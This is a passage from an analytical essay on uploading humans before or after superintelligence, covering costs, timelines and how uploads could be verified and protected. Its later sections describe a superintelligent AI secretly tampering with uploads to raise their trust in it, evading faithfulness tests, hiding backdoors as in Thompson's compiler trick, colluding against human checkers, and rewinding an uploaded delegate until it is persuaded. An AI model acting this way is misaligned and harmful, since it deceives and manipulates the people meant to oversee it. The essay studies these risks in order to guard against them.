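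If all of this is true, uploading will produce either people who can't keep up with superintelligence or minds that can but are no longer the people uploading was meant to help.

The second premise might be false. If a human with enough time could understand any idea, then running an emulation faster and copying it might be enough to understand a superintelligence's ideas, though perhaps not to match its output.

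The fourth premise is too strong for small changes. Intelligence varies widely between people, and very clever people can be as kind or as cruel as anyone else. Raising an average person to the level of the best human mathematicians therefore need not change what they care about. There is no evidence either way beyond the human range. The risk also depends on the type of change. A link to a calculator might leave a person's motives alone, but *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* notes that altering receptors could change what the person finds pleasant. An employer might do this to make an upload concentrate on its work.

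Someone could also reject the fifth premise and welcome a successor with different values, as long as it had started out human. But they would need a reason to prefer that successor to an AI, which might share more of their present values.

### Is enhancement like growing up?

Defenders of enhancement can reply that people already survive large changes. A ten-year-old becomes an adult with different interests, loyalties and moral opinions, and hardly anyone thinks the child has died or gone wrong. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul if it were gradual enough. So perhaps uploads could improve themselves in small steps, taking the next step only if they approved of the last.

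A person's approval after their mind has been changed is weak evidence that the change was good. Adults approve of having adult values, but someone who had lost all empathy might not miss it. Approval beforehand is stronger evidence, provided the person understands what they are agreeing to. Children can learn roughly where growing up leads from adults who have already done it, but the first person to go far beyond human intelligence would have nobody to ask.

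Small changes can also add up to a large one that the original person would have refused, even if every version sincerely approves of the next. If each step preserved 99% of someone's values, on some measure, and the losses compounded, 100 steps would leave about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Uploads could protect themselves in a way that children can't, by keeping an unchanged copy of the original person to question each new version. Suppose an enhanced version had given up meat. If it had done so after learning something about animals, it could explain what it had learned, and the original might come to agree. If its only reason was that it now felt differently, the original could ask the engineers to undo the change. This would make gradual enhancement considerably safer, and closer to growing up at its best, when people change their minds because they understand more.

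The check would stop working once the original could no longer follow the explanations. A chain of intermediate versions might help, with each checking the one just above it, but they might share the same blind spots because they would all descend from one person.

Careful enhancement would also be slow if each change needed a long trial, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. A superintelligence might shorten the trials by predicting the effects of each change, but the uploads would then depend on it to redesign their minds.

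## What an uploaded human costs in hardware, compared with an AI

An uploaded human would probably need far more hardware than an AI doing the same work, because an emulation has to reproduce a brain's biology, while an AI can use any method that works. The extra computation is called the emulation overhead. Updating the emulated neurons takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second of experience, so if an uploaded person takes ten seconds to multiply 83 by 97 in their head, the computer performs about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to get an answer that a processor can reach in one operation.

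Multiplication is an extreme case because computers are so good at it. Nobody knows the overhead for thinking in general, because the most efficient program that could think as well as a person is unknown. The best available guide is a comparison between estimates of the computing power needed to do what a brain does and estimates of the computing power needed to emulate one.

### Matching a brain and emulating one

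In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain's performance. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough.

Carlsmith got this range mainly by asking how simply a model could treat the brain's signals and still perform as well as the brain. For example, 100 trillion signals a second at ten operations each would take 10¹⁵ operations a second. He also used a limit from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith gave a probability of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second.

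These numbers apply only if someone has written the right software and the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. They are also not minimums, because the most efficient way to do the brain's work may be very different from the brain's.

Estimates for emulation are higher and depend on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave about 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the electrical behaviour inside each cell, and 10²⁵ for one that also tracks the cell's chemistry. The highest figure is ten million times the lowest, and nobody knows which level of detail an emulation needs.

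An emulation with five compartments per neuron would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second if the program updated every neuron and synapse at every step. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per step, so 100 trillion synapses at 10,000 steps a second need 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The neurons add only 3 × 10¹⁷. If the program instead updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, at about 100 operations per signal and one signal per synapse each second, the work on synapses falls 800-fold to 10¹⁶ operations a second. The total falls only about 27-fold, because the neurons still need updating at every step.

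At roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, the emulation would do 300 times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's central estimate, and between 3 and 30,000 times as much across his whole range.

In 2026, Isaak Freeman, who co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, gave a much higher estimate of about 600 exaFLOP/s, or 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, on 50,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Each chip would have to run at 12 petaFLOP/s, but its peak is 1.979 petaFLOP/s, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Even at that peak, 50,000 chips would run the emulation at only a sixth of human speed. The peak also applies to multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers, which is of little use for simulating neurons. On the H100's ordinary arithmetic circuits, which reach about 67 teraFLOP/s, the emulation would run about 180 times slower than a person.

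The two numbers are consistent at human speed only if the program skips nearly all of the calculation, presumably by not updating idle synapses. The number of chips may also be based on memory, since 50,000 H100s hold 4 petabytes, or 40 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses. If so, the 600 exaFLOP/s figure is for the full calculation, and the 50,000 chips are for a version that does much less computation.

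| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Match the brain's performance by any method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulate simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulate the electrical behaviour inside cells | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulate the cells' chemistry as well | 10²⁵ |
| Five compartments per neuron | Update every synapse at every step | about 10¹⁹ |
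| Five compartments per neuron | Update synapses only when signals arrive | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Freeman | Emulate a human brain on 50,000 H100s | 6 × 10²⁰ |

### The price of an hour's thought

Once the program skips idle synapses, memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, because the computer still has to store the synapses it skips. At 16 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take up 1.6 petabytes, which would fill the memory of 20,000 H100s. Simulating long-term learning could double this, because the program would also have to record things like each synapse's recent activity and calcium level. Removing the weakest half of the synapses would halve the memory, if the brain could do without them. A reasonable range is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100s.

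At $2 an hour per chip, a typical rental price, one uploaded person would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The middle estimate of $40,000 an hour comes to about $350 million a year. These figures may be too low, since GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Running the emulation at five times human speed on the same chips would cut the cost to $8,000 per hour of experience. That is still 40 times the cost of a senior professional at $200 an hour. The owner would also pay for the hours the upload slept, unless fresh copies did all the work.

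AI is much cheaper than an uploaded human. A leading model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, not counting any reasoning it writes first. An upload who spent four hours on the memo would cost $160,000 at human speed, or $32,000 at five times human speed. The memos might differ in quality, but the upload's would have to be far better to justify the price.

The Navier–Stokes project allows a comparison on harder work. Willison estimates that everything OpenAI's agents wrote for it would have cost about $15 million at public prices. The same money would pay to run one uploaded mathematician at five times human speed for about 16 days, which the upload would experience as 11 weeks. Few mathematicians would expect to solve a 90-year-old open problem in 11 weeks.

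Memory also makes it expensive to retire copies at slow speeds, an option Hanson and Karnofsky suggest. An upload running at a thousandth of human speed needs as much memory as one running at full speed, because it has as many synapses. A thousand retired copies could take turns on one set of chips and be kept in ordinary storage between turns, which would cut each copy's share of the chip cost to $350,000 a year. But storing each copy's 1.6 petabytes at $20 per terabyte a month would cost another $384,000 a year, and running the copy even more slowly would not reduce that.

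Someone has to scan the brain before a computer can emulate it. The cheapest foreseeable method is probably expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can make out its synapses. Scanning a human brain in a year might take 16,000 microscopes costing up to $4 billion in total, as much as running the emulation for 11 years. This assumes that engineers can combine the fastest microscopes with the sharpest method of preparing tissue. Copies of one person would share the cost of a scan. Each new person would need another scan, but the same microscopes could do several before they wore out.

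### Every AI chip in the world

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were running. If each uploaded human needed 20,000 H100s, 16 million could run 800 people. The range of 10,000 to 40,000 per person gives 400 to 1,600 people, and every other use of AI would have to stop to run them.

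The same chips could run far more AI workers than uploads. If one copy of a leading model needs 16 H100s, the world's chips could run a million copies, each of which could handle many conversations at once. Future models may be larger, but even if each copy needed 100 H100s, the chips could still run 160,000 copies, or 200 for every upload.

The table applies this to the whole world and to two of the companies in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last row assumes that the total computing power of the world's working AI chips tripled during 2026, roughly as it did in 2025.

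| | H100-equivalents | Uploaded humans | AI copies at 16 chips each | AI copies at 100 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 615,000 | 31 | 38,000 | 6,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 87 | 109,000 | 17,000 |
| World, end of 2025 | 16 million | 800 | 1 million | 160,000 |
| World, end of 2026 | 48 million | 2,400 | 3 million | 480,000 |

The numbers of uploads are less certain than they look because they depend on converting other chips into H100s. Epoch AI does this by comparing how fast the chips do 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that the conversion works less well for tasks with other bottlenecks. A chip that counts as one H100 may have much less memory than a real H100, and so hold a smaller part of a brain.

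Electricity adds to the cost. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, one upload would need about 22 megawatts, which is as much as 17,000 average American homes use and about a million times what a living brain uses. It might need less, since many of the chips would mostly be storing idle synapses.

The plan in which delegates check an AI's claims for everyone else might need only a few hundred uploads. Uploading all eight billion people would take 160 trillion H100s, ten million times as many as were running at the end of 2025. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling every year, it would reach that level in about 15 years, but Epoch AI argues that the current pace can't last unless the economy is transformed. On today's hardware, eight billion uploads would also use about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts,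 as much as all the sunlight that hits the Earth.

### What could narrow the gap

Better chips would make both uploads and AIs cheaper. If memory became ten times cheaper, both would cost a tenth as much, but an upload would still need more than a thousand times as much memory as an AI. To narrow the gap, engineers would have to find savings that lower the cost of uploads more than the cost of AIs.

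Some of an emulation's disadvantage comes from using chips designed for AI. An H100 is about 30 times faster at multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers than at ordinary arithmetic. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, but an emulation can't make much use of that speed. Chips with memory and processing in the same place could remove much of this disadvantage, though they would not reduce the number of synapses to simulate. AI companies have spent years fitting their chips and models to each other, so emulations probably have more to gain from new designs.

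Modelling each neuron as a single point instead of several compartments would cut the computation to perhaps a hundredth, but the list of synapses would take up just as much memory. Storing each synapse's properties less precisely would reduce the memory per synapse from 16 bytes to about 10. Going much lower would be hard, because the computer also has to record which neuron the synapse connects to, and that number can't be rounded.

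Removing the weakest 90% of synapses would cut the computer memory an emulation needs tenfold. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and trying it first on a person would be risky. The weak synapses might be mostly noise, or they might hold memories the person rarely uses.

A more drastic approach is distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. Engineers could record the activity of each region of an emulated brain and replace the region with a smaller network trained on the recordings. If the brain divides neatly into regions, this might reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour well. Capturing how someone's beliefs and character would develop over years is much harder. The engineers might have to run the full emulation through years of experience to collect the training data, which would be very expensive and would treat a person's life as a source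 of data.

If the distilled network learned only from what the person said and did, distillation could also turn an emulation back into a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. Training the network to copy each region's internal activity would preserve more of the person. But distillation would reduce the hardware needed by leaving things out, and nobody knows what can be left out without losing the person.

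AI developers can make the same kinds of savings with much less at stake. They regularly replace models with smaller ones that do the same work, and it usually doesn't matter if the new model has a different character. They can also leave out any feature the brain has because it is biological, such as its slow signals or the circuits that control breathing. The cost gap could therefore widen even if emulations became much cheaper.

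Uploads do have one advantage, because they arrive already trained. Training an AI takes far more computation than using it once. In Carlsmith's example, training an image classifier took a billion times as much computation as classifying one picture. But developers can spread the cost of training over millions of copies, and they will probably have paid to train human-level AI long before anyone can upload a human.

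A superintelligence might also be much larger than today's models. If each copy needed 20,000 H100s, it would cost as much to run as an upload. The upload still would not have parity, because it would be an ordinary human mind using as much hardware as a superintelligence.

### A limited share of matter and energy

Advances in technology could eventually make all these prices irrelevant. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov considers what would still limit humans once there is little left to invent. Humans could then have the best possible hardware, and uploads might gradually turn themselves into more efficient kinds of mind until no emulation overhead was left. But a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation, so if AIs held nearly all the matter and energy, nobody living on humanity's share could grow to match the strongest AIs.

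Nesov does not expect people in this position to be poor. If the AIs cared even slightly about humans and granted them a share of resources, superintelligent help could make human life about as good as that share allowed. But humans could never grow beyond it. In the very distant future, as energy ran out everywhere, a small share would also limit how long they could live.

If the AIs left humanity the sunlight that hits the Earth and took the rest of the Sun's output, each of eight billion people would have about 22 megawatts. At the efficiency of a living brain, that would power as much thought as a million human brains. But the AIs would have about two billion times as much power as all of humanity, and no invention could change that ratio. People could pool their shares to build a few larger minds, or even a single one, but that wouldn't change the ratio either.

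The argument is weaker if humanity's share includes whole stars. Nesov points out that only so much matter can be gathered around one star, and that signals between the parts of a mind spread over many stars would take years. The largest mind that can think quickly may therefore be about the size of one star system. Humans with a star of their own could then match any single fast-thinking AI, even if the AIs had billions of other stars.

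Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable. If each has around 100 billion stars, giving every living person a star would use only one in 50 billion of them. Humans with a tiny share of the reachable universe might therefore come close to parity, though the AIs could still put many star-sized minds to work on problems that can wait years for an answer. If humans had only a tiny share of one solar system, they would be far behind.

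### What a smaller share could buy

A mind with a thousandth of another's computing power may be much more than a thousandth as capable. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to a mind's ability, a thousandfold advantage adds that amount only three times, and a two-billionfold advantage about nine times. But nobody knows how large that amount would be. Three tenfold increases might make the difference between a good mathematician and an excellent one, or between a dog and a human.

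Diminishing returns are also less reassuring in a contest, because a moderate advantage can decide nearly every game. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a chess program's rating. A thousandfold advantage is about ten doublings, or 500 rating points, which gives the stronger program an expected score of about 95% under the standard rating formula. The weaker program could lose almost every match even if it played better than any human.

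Humans would need less computing power to check the AIs' answers than to compete with them. If checking an answer took 1% of the computation needed to find it, humans with a thousandth of the AIs' computing power could check a tenth of their answers, choosing the ones that affected humans most.

A modest share of computing power might be enough for bargaining too, since beyond some point more would probably add little to a negotiator's understanding of an offer. The security of humanity's share might matter more than its size, since a large share is worth little in a negotiation if the other side can take it back.

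## If superintelligence comes first, it builds the emulations

Even people with a secure share of hardware and energy would need someone to upload them. If superintelligence arrives before brain emulation, it will probably design the scanners and chips and write the emulation software, because it will do this better than human engineers. People would then have to decide whether to let it take their brains apart with technology they could not have built and might not understand. If emulation arrives first, human engineers will know how it works, and the first uploaded people can help inspect whatever AI builds later.

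### Which is likely to come first

Most people who have studied the question expect AI to arrive first. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's. Of those who answered, 89% thought such minds unlikely to appear before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or beats humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median probability that digital minds would come first was 27.5%.

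The survey also asked what the first digital mind would be. The median estimates were 50% for a machine-learning system and 15% for a brain simulation, even though respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle. They pointed out that investment is going into machine learning and that past brain-simulation projects fell short of their goals. One reason they gave for expecting AGI first was that emulation could precede it only if developers agreed to stop work on AGI.

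These figures are only indirect evidence about uploading. Someone who expects conscious chatbots soon would give brain simulations a low chance of being the first digital mind, whatever they thought about emulation and AGI. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. But that bias would tend to make the forecasts for digital minds too early, so it doesn't weaken the case that AGI comes first. The survey took place in early 2025, well before AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

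Eon, the company behind the virtual fly, is more optimistic about emulation. It plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly's. Mapping the fly took six years, and researchers expect the mouse to take another 10 to 15, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT. Wright calls Eon's schedule ambitious, "to put it mildly", because a nine-year project had only recently mapped part of a mouse's visual system. Even with an optimistic budget, Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and thinks it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

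Even a project led by humans would need fairly advanced AI to map a human brain, because people could not check the wiring by hand. For the cubic millimetre of human cortex mapped so far, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. AI already does most of the tracing, and Google Research has made its tracing software faster and more accurate by training it on artificial neurons as well as real ones.

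Even with help from human-level AI, emulation would probably still take years, because some steps depend on chemistry and living tissue. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change with experience, because laboratory neurons mature slowly. Emulating and testing a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human 2 to 4 more. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months, with little allowance for failed attempts. A superintelligence could replace some experiments with simulations, but it would still have to check the simulations against real tissue at least once.

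### Davidad's plan to upload people before 2040

In 2023, davidad proposed a way to upload people before 2040, given unlimited money. The written discussion *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* includes his estimate of the cost of scanning. Technicians would use expansion microscopy to make the brain 11 times as large in each direction, then image it with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer at a time:

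- The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which swells to 1.9 cubic metres (1,400 × 11³).
- A microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so one microscope would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or six million years.
- To finish in ten years, the project needs about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

At one per square metre, the microscopes would need about as much floor space as Tesla's Nevada factory. The whole project, including research and operations, would cost roughly $500 billion over 15 years, according to the discussion. The more recent estimate of 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan works out almost 400 times lower than davidad's because it assumes much faster microscopes.

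A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, could do the scanning far more cheaply. Davidad assumes engineers can make X-ray imaging ten times faster, and estimates one beamline would then need about 3,000 years. So 300 beamlines costing $10 million each could finish in ten years for $3 billion.

But X-rays can't distinguish the many kinds of membrane protein that davidad wants to measure. The cheap method would therefore work only if the shape of a cell and the size of its synapses reveal which proteins it contains. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to use the slower microscopes to map the proteins in samples from every brain area.

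AI could bring the cost down, though perhaps too late for the plan to beat superintelligence. Davidad expects AI to speed up image analysis first, then the modelling of neurons, then the operation and design of microscopes. The hardest part to automate would be managing microscope factories and repairs, which he thinks requires something close to superintelligence. If so, AI would make the plan affordable only around the time superintelligence arrived.

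### The case for racing to upload people

Advocates of uploading people before superintelligence hope uploads could work out how to make AI safe. AI companies want AI systems to do much of this research, but it is hard to tell whether those systems share human goals. An accurate upload of a trusted researcher would start with that researcher's goals and could do the same work faster. Uploaded people could also supervise AI systems more closely than biological people can. A society that had learned to police people who could think fast and copy themselves might also be better prepared for AIs with the same abilities.

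Critics reply that such a project would produce dangerous knowledge long before it emulated a person. For example, an accurate model of how neurons learn could help AI developers years before anyone could emulate a whole brain. If the project then stalled, which is likely for anything so difficult, it would have sped up the AI it was meant to overtake. Researchers could not avoid this by copying brains without understanding them, because they would need partial models to test their work. If they used machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge, the result might be intelligent but not think like a human.

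This objection has become weaker as AI has advanced without much help from neuroscience. By a rough estimate, spending an extra $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. But AI's progress also leaves less time to develop emulation first, which weakens the case for racing more than it weakens the objection. The first uploaded researchers would also cost at least $8,000 per hour of experience, so few safety teams could afford many of them.

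Uploads could probably come first only if governments paused AI development. If a pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 54% chance of lasting one year (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), but only a 16% chance of lasting three. The pause would also have to start when AI was good enough to trace the wiring of a human brain but not yet superintelligent.

### An upload that is nearly right

If nobody pauses AI, a superintelligence may offer to upload people. A hostile one might have little reason to fake uploads, since it could ignore humans or get rid of them. If people somehow knew that it was aligned, they would only have to worry about mistakes. The most difficult case is an AI that is generally helpful but would find people easier to deal with if they trusted it more. It could increase that trust in everyone it uploaded and change nothing else, perhaps with good intentions.

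Even defining what people should ask for is hard. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, points out that no emulation can match a brain exactly, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic and tiny differences soon grow into large ones. People would have to decide which differences to accept, and even a small, consistent error in how the AI models serotonin, one of the brain's chemical signals, might turn the uploaded person into a psychopath.

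Checks on individual synapses could miss this kind of error, because each synapse might stay within the brain's normal random variation. Across 100 trillion synapses, small errors in random directions would mostly cancel and add up to about 10 million times the size of one error (√10¹⁴ = 10⁷), while errors in the same direction would add up to 100 trillion times.

Yudkowsky does not want an AI to look for these errors by running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each, since that could mean creating and killing millions of people. He would prefer to test only small pieces of brain, up to perhaps two interacting columns of cortex. Such tests are much less likely to harm anyone, but they could miss errors that matter only across the whole brain.

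In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, suggested a contest between two equally capable AIs, in which one would build the model and the other would try to tell it apart from the real person by its behaviour. People would need to trust the second AI, but if they had a trustworthy superintelligence, they could ask it to do the uploading. The contest would be more useful if people trusted neither AI but the two had different goals, so that each gained by exposing the other. It would fail if the AIs did better by cooperating against the humans.

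### How a dishonest builder could pass the tests

There is still no agreed test for whether an upload is faithful, even if its builder is honest. Carboncopies Foundation reports that the field has no consensus on a full list of criteria, and Eon Systems says it is drafting a standard.

Watching how the upload behaves is the obvious test, but it can be misleading, as Eon's virtual fly shows, since the fly's body could already walk and groom. Long conversations with a human upload would reveal more, but they might end too soon. If the emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, the person might seem normal for a day and then gradually change, as people can after years of taking a drug. At five times human speed, observing ten years of an upload's development would take two years. A dishonest builder could also program a change to begin after the tests had finished.

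Friends and relatives might notice things no examiner would think to look for. But they would expect someone who had just lost their body to seem a little different, and many would badly want the upload to be genuine. Asking about secrets nobody had written down would expose an imitation trained on diaries and messages, but not an altered emulation, because the builder would have scanned the brain that held those secrets. The upload could remember every detail of a friendship and differ from the original only in trusting the AI more.

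Recordings of the person's brain would allow a deeper comparison. Before the scan, doctors could record some neurons while the person watched a film, then show the upload the same film and compare the activity of the same neurons. The activity would match only statistically, because brain dynamics are chaotic. Electrodes also usually reach a few thousand neurons at most, and a builder who knew which ones the doctors had recorded could copy those accurately and alter others.

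Keeping the choice of neurons secret would help against large changes but not small ones. Suppose doctors recorded 1,000 neurons, chosen secretly and at random, and could recognise any altered one. If the superintelligence had altered one neuron in every 1,000, the doctors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If it had altered one in every 100,000, or 860,000 neurons, their chance would be about 1%. They would also need recording equipment that the superintelligence had not designed.

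People could also ask the upload whether it has changed. A successful upload "should feel like you", according to Eon Systems (2026), but an unfaithful one might too. To notice a change, the upload would have to compare its present self with its memories, and the builder could have altered both. Even if its memories were accurate, an upload that had come to trust the AI might attribute that trust to how well the uploading had gone.

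Someone who used all of these tests would probably catch crude fakes and many honest mistakes, but would be much less likely to catch a fake made by a builder that was far cleverer and knew the tests in advance.

### Why reading the code is not enough

Instead of testing the upload, experts could inspect the program that runs it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how even a perfect inspection of a program's source code could fail. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described hiding a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. It took three steps:

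1. Thompson altered the compiler so that it recognised Unix's login program and added a secret password that worked for every account. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would find the trick.
2. A second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code. Whenever someone used it to build a new version of the compiler, it inserted both alterations.
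3. Thompson could then delete both alterations from the source code. The binary version put them back each time someone rebuilt the compiler, so the backdoor survived without appearing in any source code.

Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". A flaw hidden at a lower level, in the instructions built into a chip, would be almost impossible to detect.

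An uploaded person would depend on many such layers. Experts might read all the emulation software and find nothing wrong, even though a compiler or chip designed by the AI made every upload slightly more obedient. The programs they used to inspect the upload could also hide the change. Most of an upload would be more than a petabyte of numbers describing synapses rather than readable code, and nobody knows what a suspicious set of synapses looks like.

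### Independent rebuilding, animal tests and human-made chips

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, counters Thompson's trick by checking a suspect compiler with a second, independent one. The second compiler translates the suspect's source code into a new compiler, which then translates the same source code again. If the suspect has no backdoor, the result should match it bit for bit. A backdoor would escape detection only if the second compiler contained it too.

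The second compiler can be slow and simple, so people could write one themselves and use it to check a superintelligence's tools. They could also check the brain map by re-imaging small samples of the swollen tissue with their own microscopes. But Wheeler's method shows only that a program matches its source code. If the AI had put a harmful rule in the source code, disguised as neuroscience that no human understood, both versions would contain it.

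In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg suggests another test. Engineers would build an artificial network that does a known calculation, produce a fake scan of it disguised as brain tissue, and check whether the mapping software could recover the calculation. They would know the right answer, which they wouldn't for a real brain. To cheat, the AI would have to recognise which scans were fake, and a superintelligence might well be able to.

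Animal tests would also catch many honest mistakes, but they could miss deliberate tampering. Researchers could teach a mouse to find its way through a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulated mouse remembered the route. They might repeat the test on monkeys before risking a person. But Thompson's compiler worked properly except on the programs it was designed to tamper with. Similarly, an AI that wanted to change people's politics could emulate every animal accurately and alter only the human emulations.

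People could avoid the risk from AI-designed chips by running uploads on chips that humans had designed before superintelligence. If each upload needs 20,000 H100s, the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could support fewer than 1,000 uploads, at no more than about five times human speed. People would still need to trust the software and the synapse data, unless they had produced those themselves. Uploads confined to old chips would also fall further behind an AI that could use new ones, which would make parity harder to reach.

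### Help from untrustworthy emulations

The first emulations that humans build might not be trustworthy either. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that they might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had altered, often in strange ways, to be more productive. A company or country that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous competitive advantage. Shulman therefore proposes shortening the wait by having the early emulations research how to make trustworthy ones, while humans watch for sabotage and escape attempts.

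Human supervision would slow this research down. Trustworthy emulations running 100 times as fast as humans could finish a project in 1% of the time a human team would need. If supervising untrustworthy ones added 5% of the human team's time, the project would take 6% of that time, making it about 17 times faster instead of 100. Shulman argues that the gain could still be large.

The plan works only if the supervisors can recognise sabotage. They might manage this with damaged emulations of human minds, which would probably be no cleverer than the supervisors, but not with a superintelligence. People could try the same approach with AI close to human ability, having it do most of the work on emulation while they can still check the results. This looks like the most realistic way to get uploads that humans have good reason to trust. But it would probably take years, and everyone involved would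 have to resist building a cleverer AI to finish sooner.

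## What the owner of the hardware could do to an uploaded person, and what could prevent it

Even a faithful upload built by trustworthy people would have to run on a machine, and whoever physically controlled that machine would be its host. Unlike a biological brain, which sits inside a skull, an upload's brain would be a collection of files that the host could open, change or delete. Sandberg pointed this out in a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulations. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes him as saying that uploads could also suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying".

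The philosopher Chomanski asks readers to imagine a device hidden in someone's body. Whoever holds the remote control can change that person's mood, intelligence or personality, or kill them. An upload would be in a similar position. Small children also depend on others to survive, but an upload would have an adult's mind, and its dependence might never end.

### What a host could do

If nothing protected the upload, a host could:

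- Read its thoughts. The activity of every neuron would be in the computer's memory, although the host would have to know how that brain represented ideas to make sense of it. A host that did know could find out the worst offer the upload would accept in a negotiation.
- Edit its mind. As with tampering before it first ran, the upload might be unable to tell.
- Copy it, and force the copies to work or torture them. The original would notice nothing.
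- Rewind it to an earlier state. The upload would forget everything since then, including any promises the host had made.
- Choose everything it saw and heard. The host could invent news, imitate the upload's friends or cut off all contact.
- Slow it down. This would feel like nothing, because the upload's virtual clocks would slow down too. At a hundredth of human speed, a month set aside for consultation would last about seven hours.
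- Pause it. The upload might wake a century later thinking no time had passed, or never wake.
- Delete it. A backup elsewhere would help only if somebody agreed to run it.

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza describe someone who runs a simulated world as having "godlike powers" over the people in it. Karnofsky points out that a kind host could use these powers to spare uploads hunger, disease and pain, and to make it impossible for one upload to hit another. But the same powers could keep a dictator in control forever, if the software reset everyone to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take over.

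Some of these powers would destroy capability parity without obviously harming the upload. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg asked in a talk whether emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they can deal properly with the rest of society. That right would be too weak to let an upload keep up with a superintelligence, because a host could respect it and still leave the upload thinking far more slowly than the AI.

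### Retrying a conversation until it works

Rewinding an uploaded person to an earlier state would let a host win arguments against someone just as clever as itself. Suppose a superintelligence hosts an uploaded delegate and needs the delegate's approval for a new data centre. It saves the delegate's state and presents its case. If the delegate refuses, the host restores the saved state and tries a different argument. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 attempts give the host a 95% chance of winning approval (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The delegate would remember only the last conversation, in which the host made an unusually good case.

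The retries would be fairly cheap. At $8,000 per hour of experience, a ten-minute conversation costs about $1,300, so 3,000 of them would cost about $4 million, much less than a large data centre. They would take about four days on one set of chips running at five times human speed.

A host could also train a language model to imitate the upload, using everything the upload had said, then test arguments on the model and use only the best one on the upload. The imitation would be less accurate than the upload, but encryption would not prevent this because the host would not need access to the upload's mind. The same method would work on biological people who had left a long enough record.

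### Owning the machines

Sandberg's first suggestion is that uploads should own the hardware they run on, or that the law should protect it, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". The hardware for one person might be 20,000 GPUs using 22 megawatts. An upload that owned it would still need other people or machines to supply the electricity, replace broken parts and guard the doors, and any of them could pause the upload by cutting the power.

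The hardware would also be worth stealing, because it could run about 1,250 copies of an AI that needs 16 chips. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to processor time, but could destabilise world politics if that time was easy to steal. They also thought that publishing emulation software openly would make it safer if people could keep their computers secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they couldn't. They leaned towards thinking that people could.

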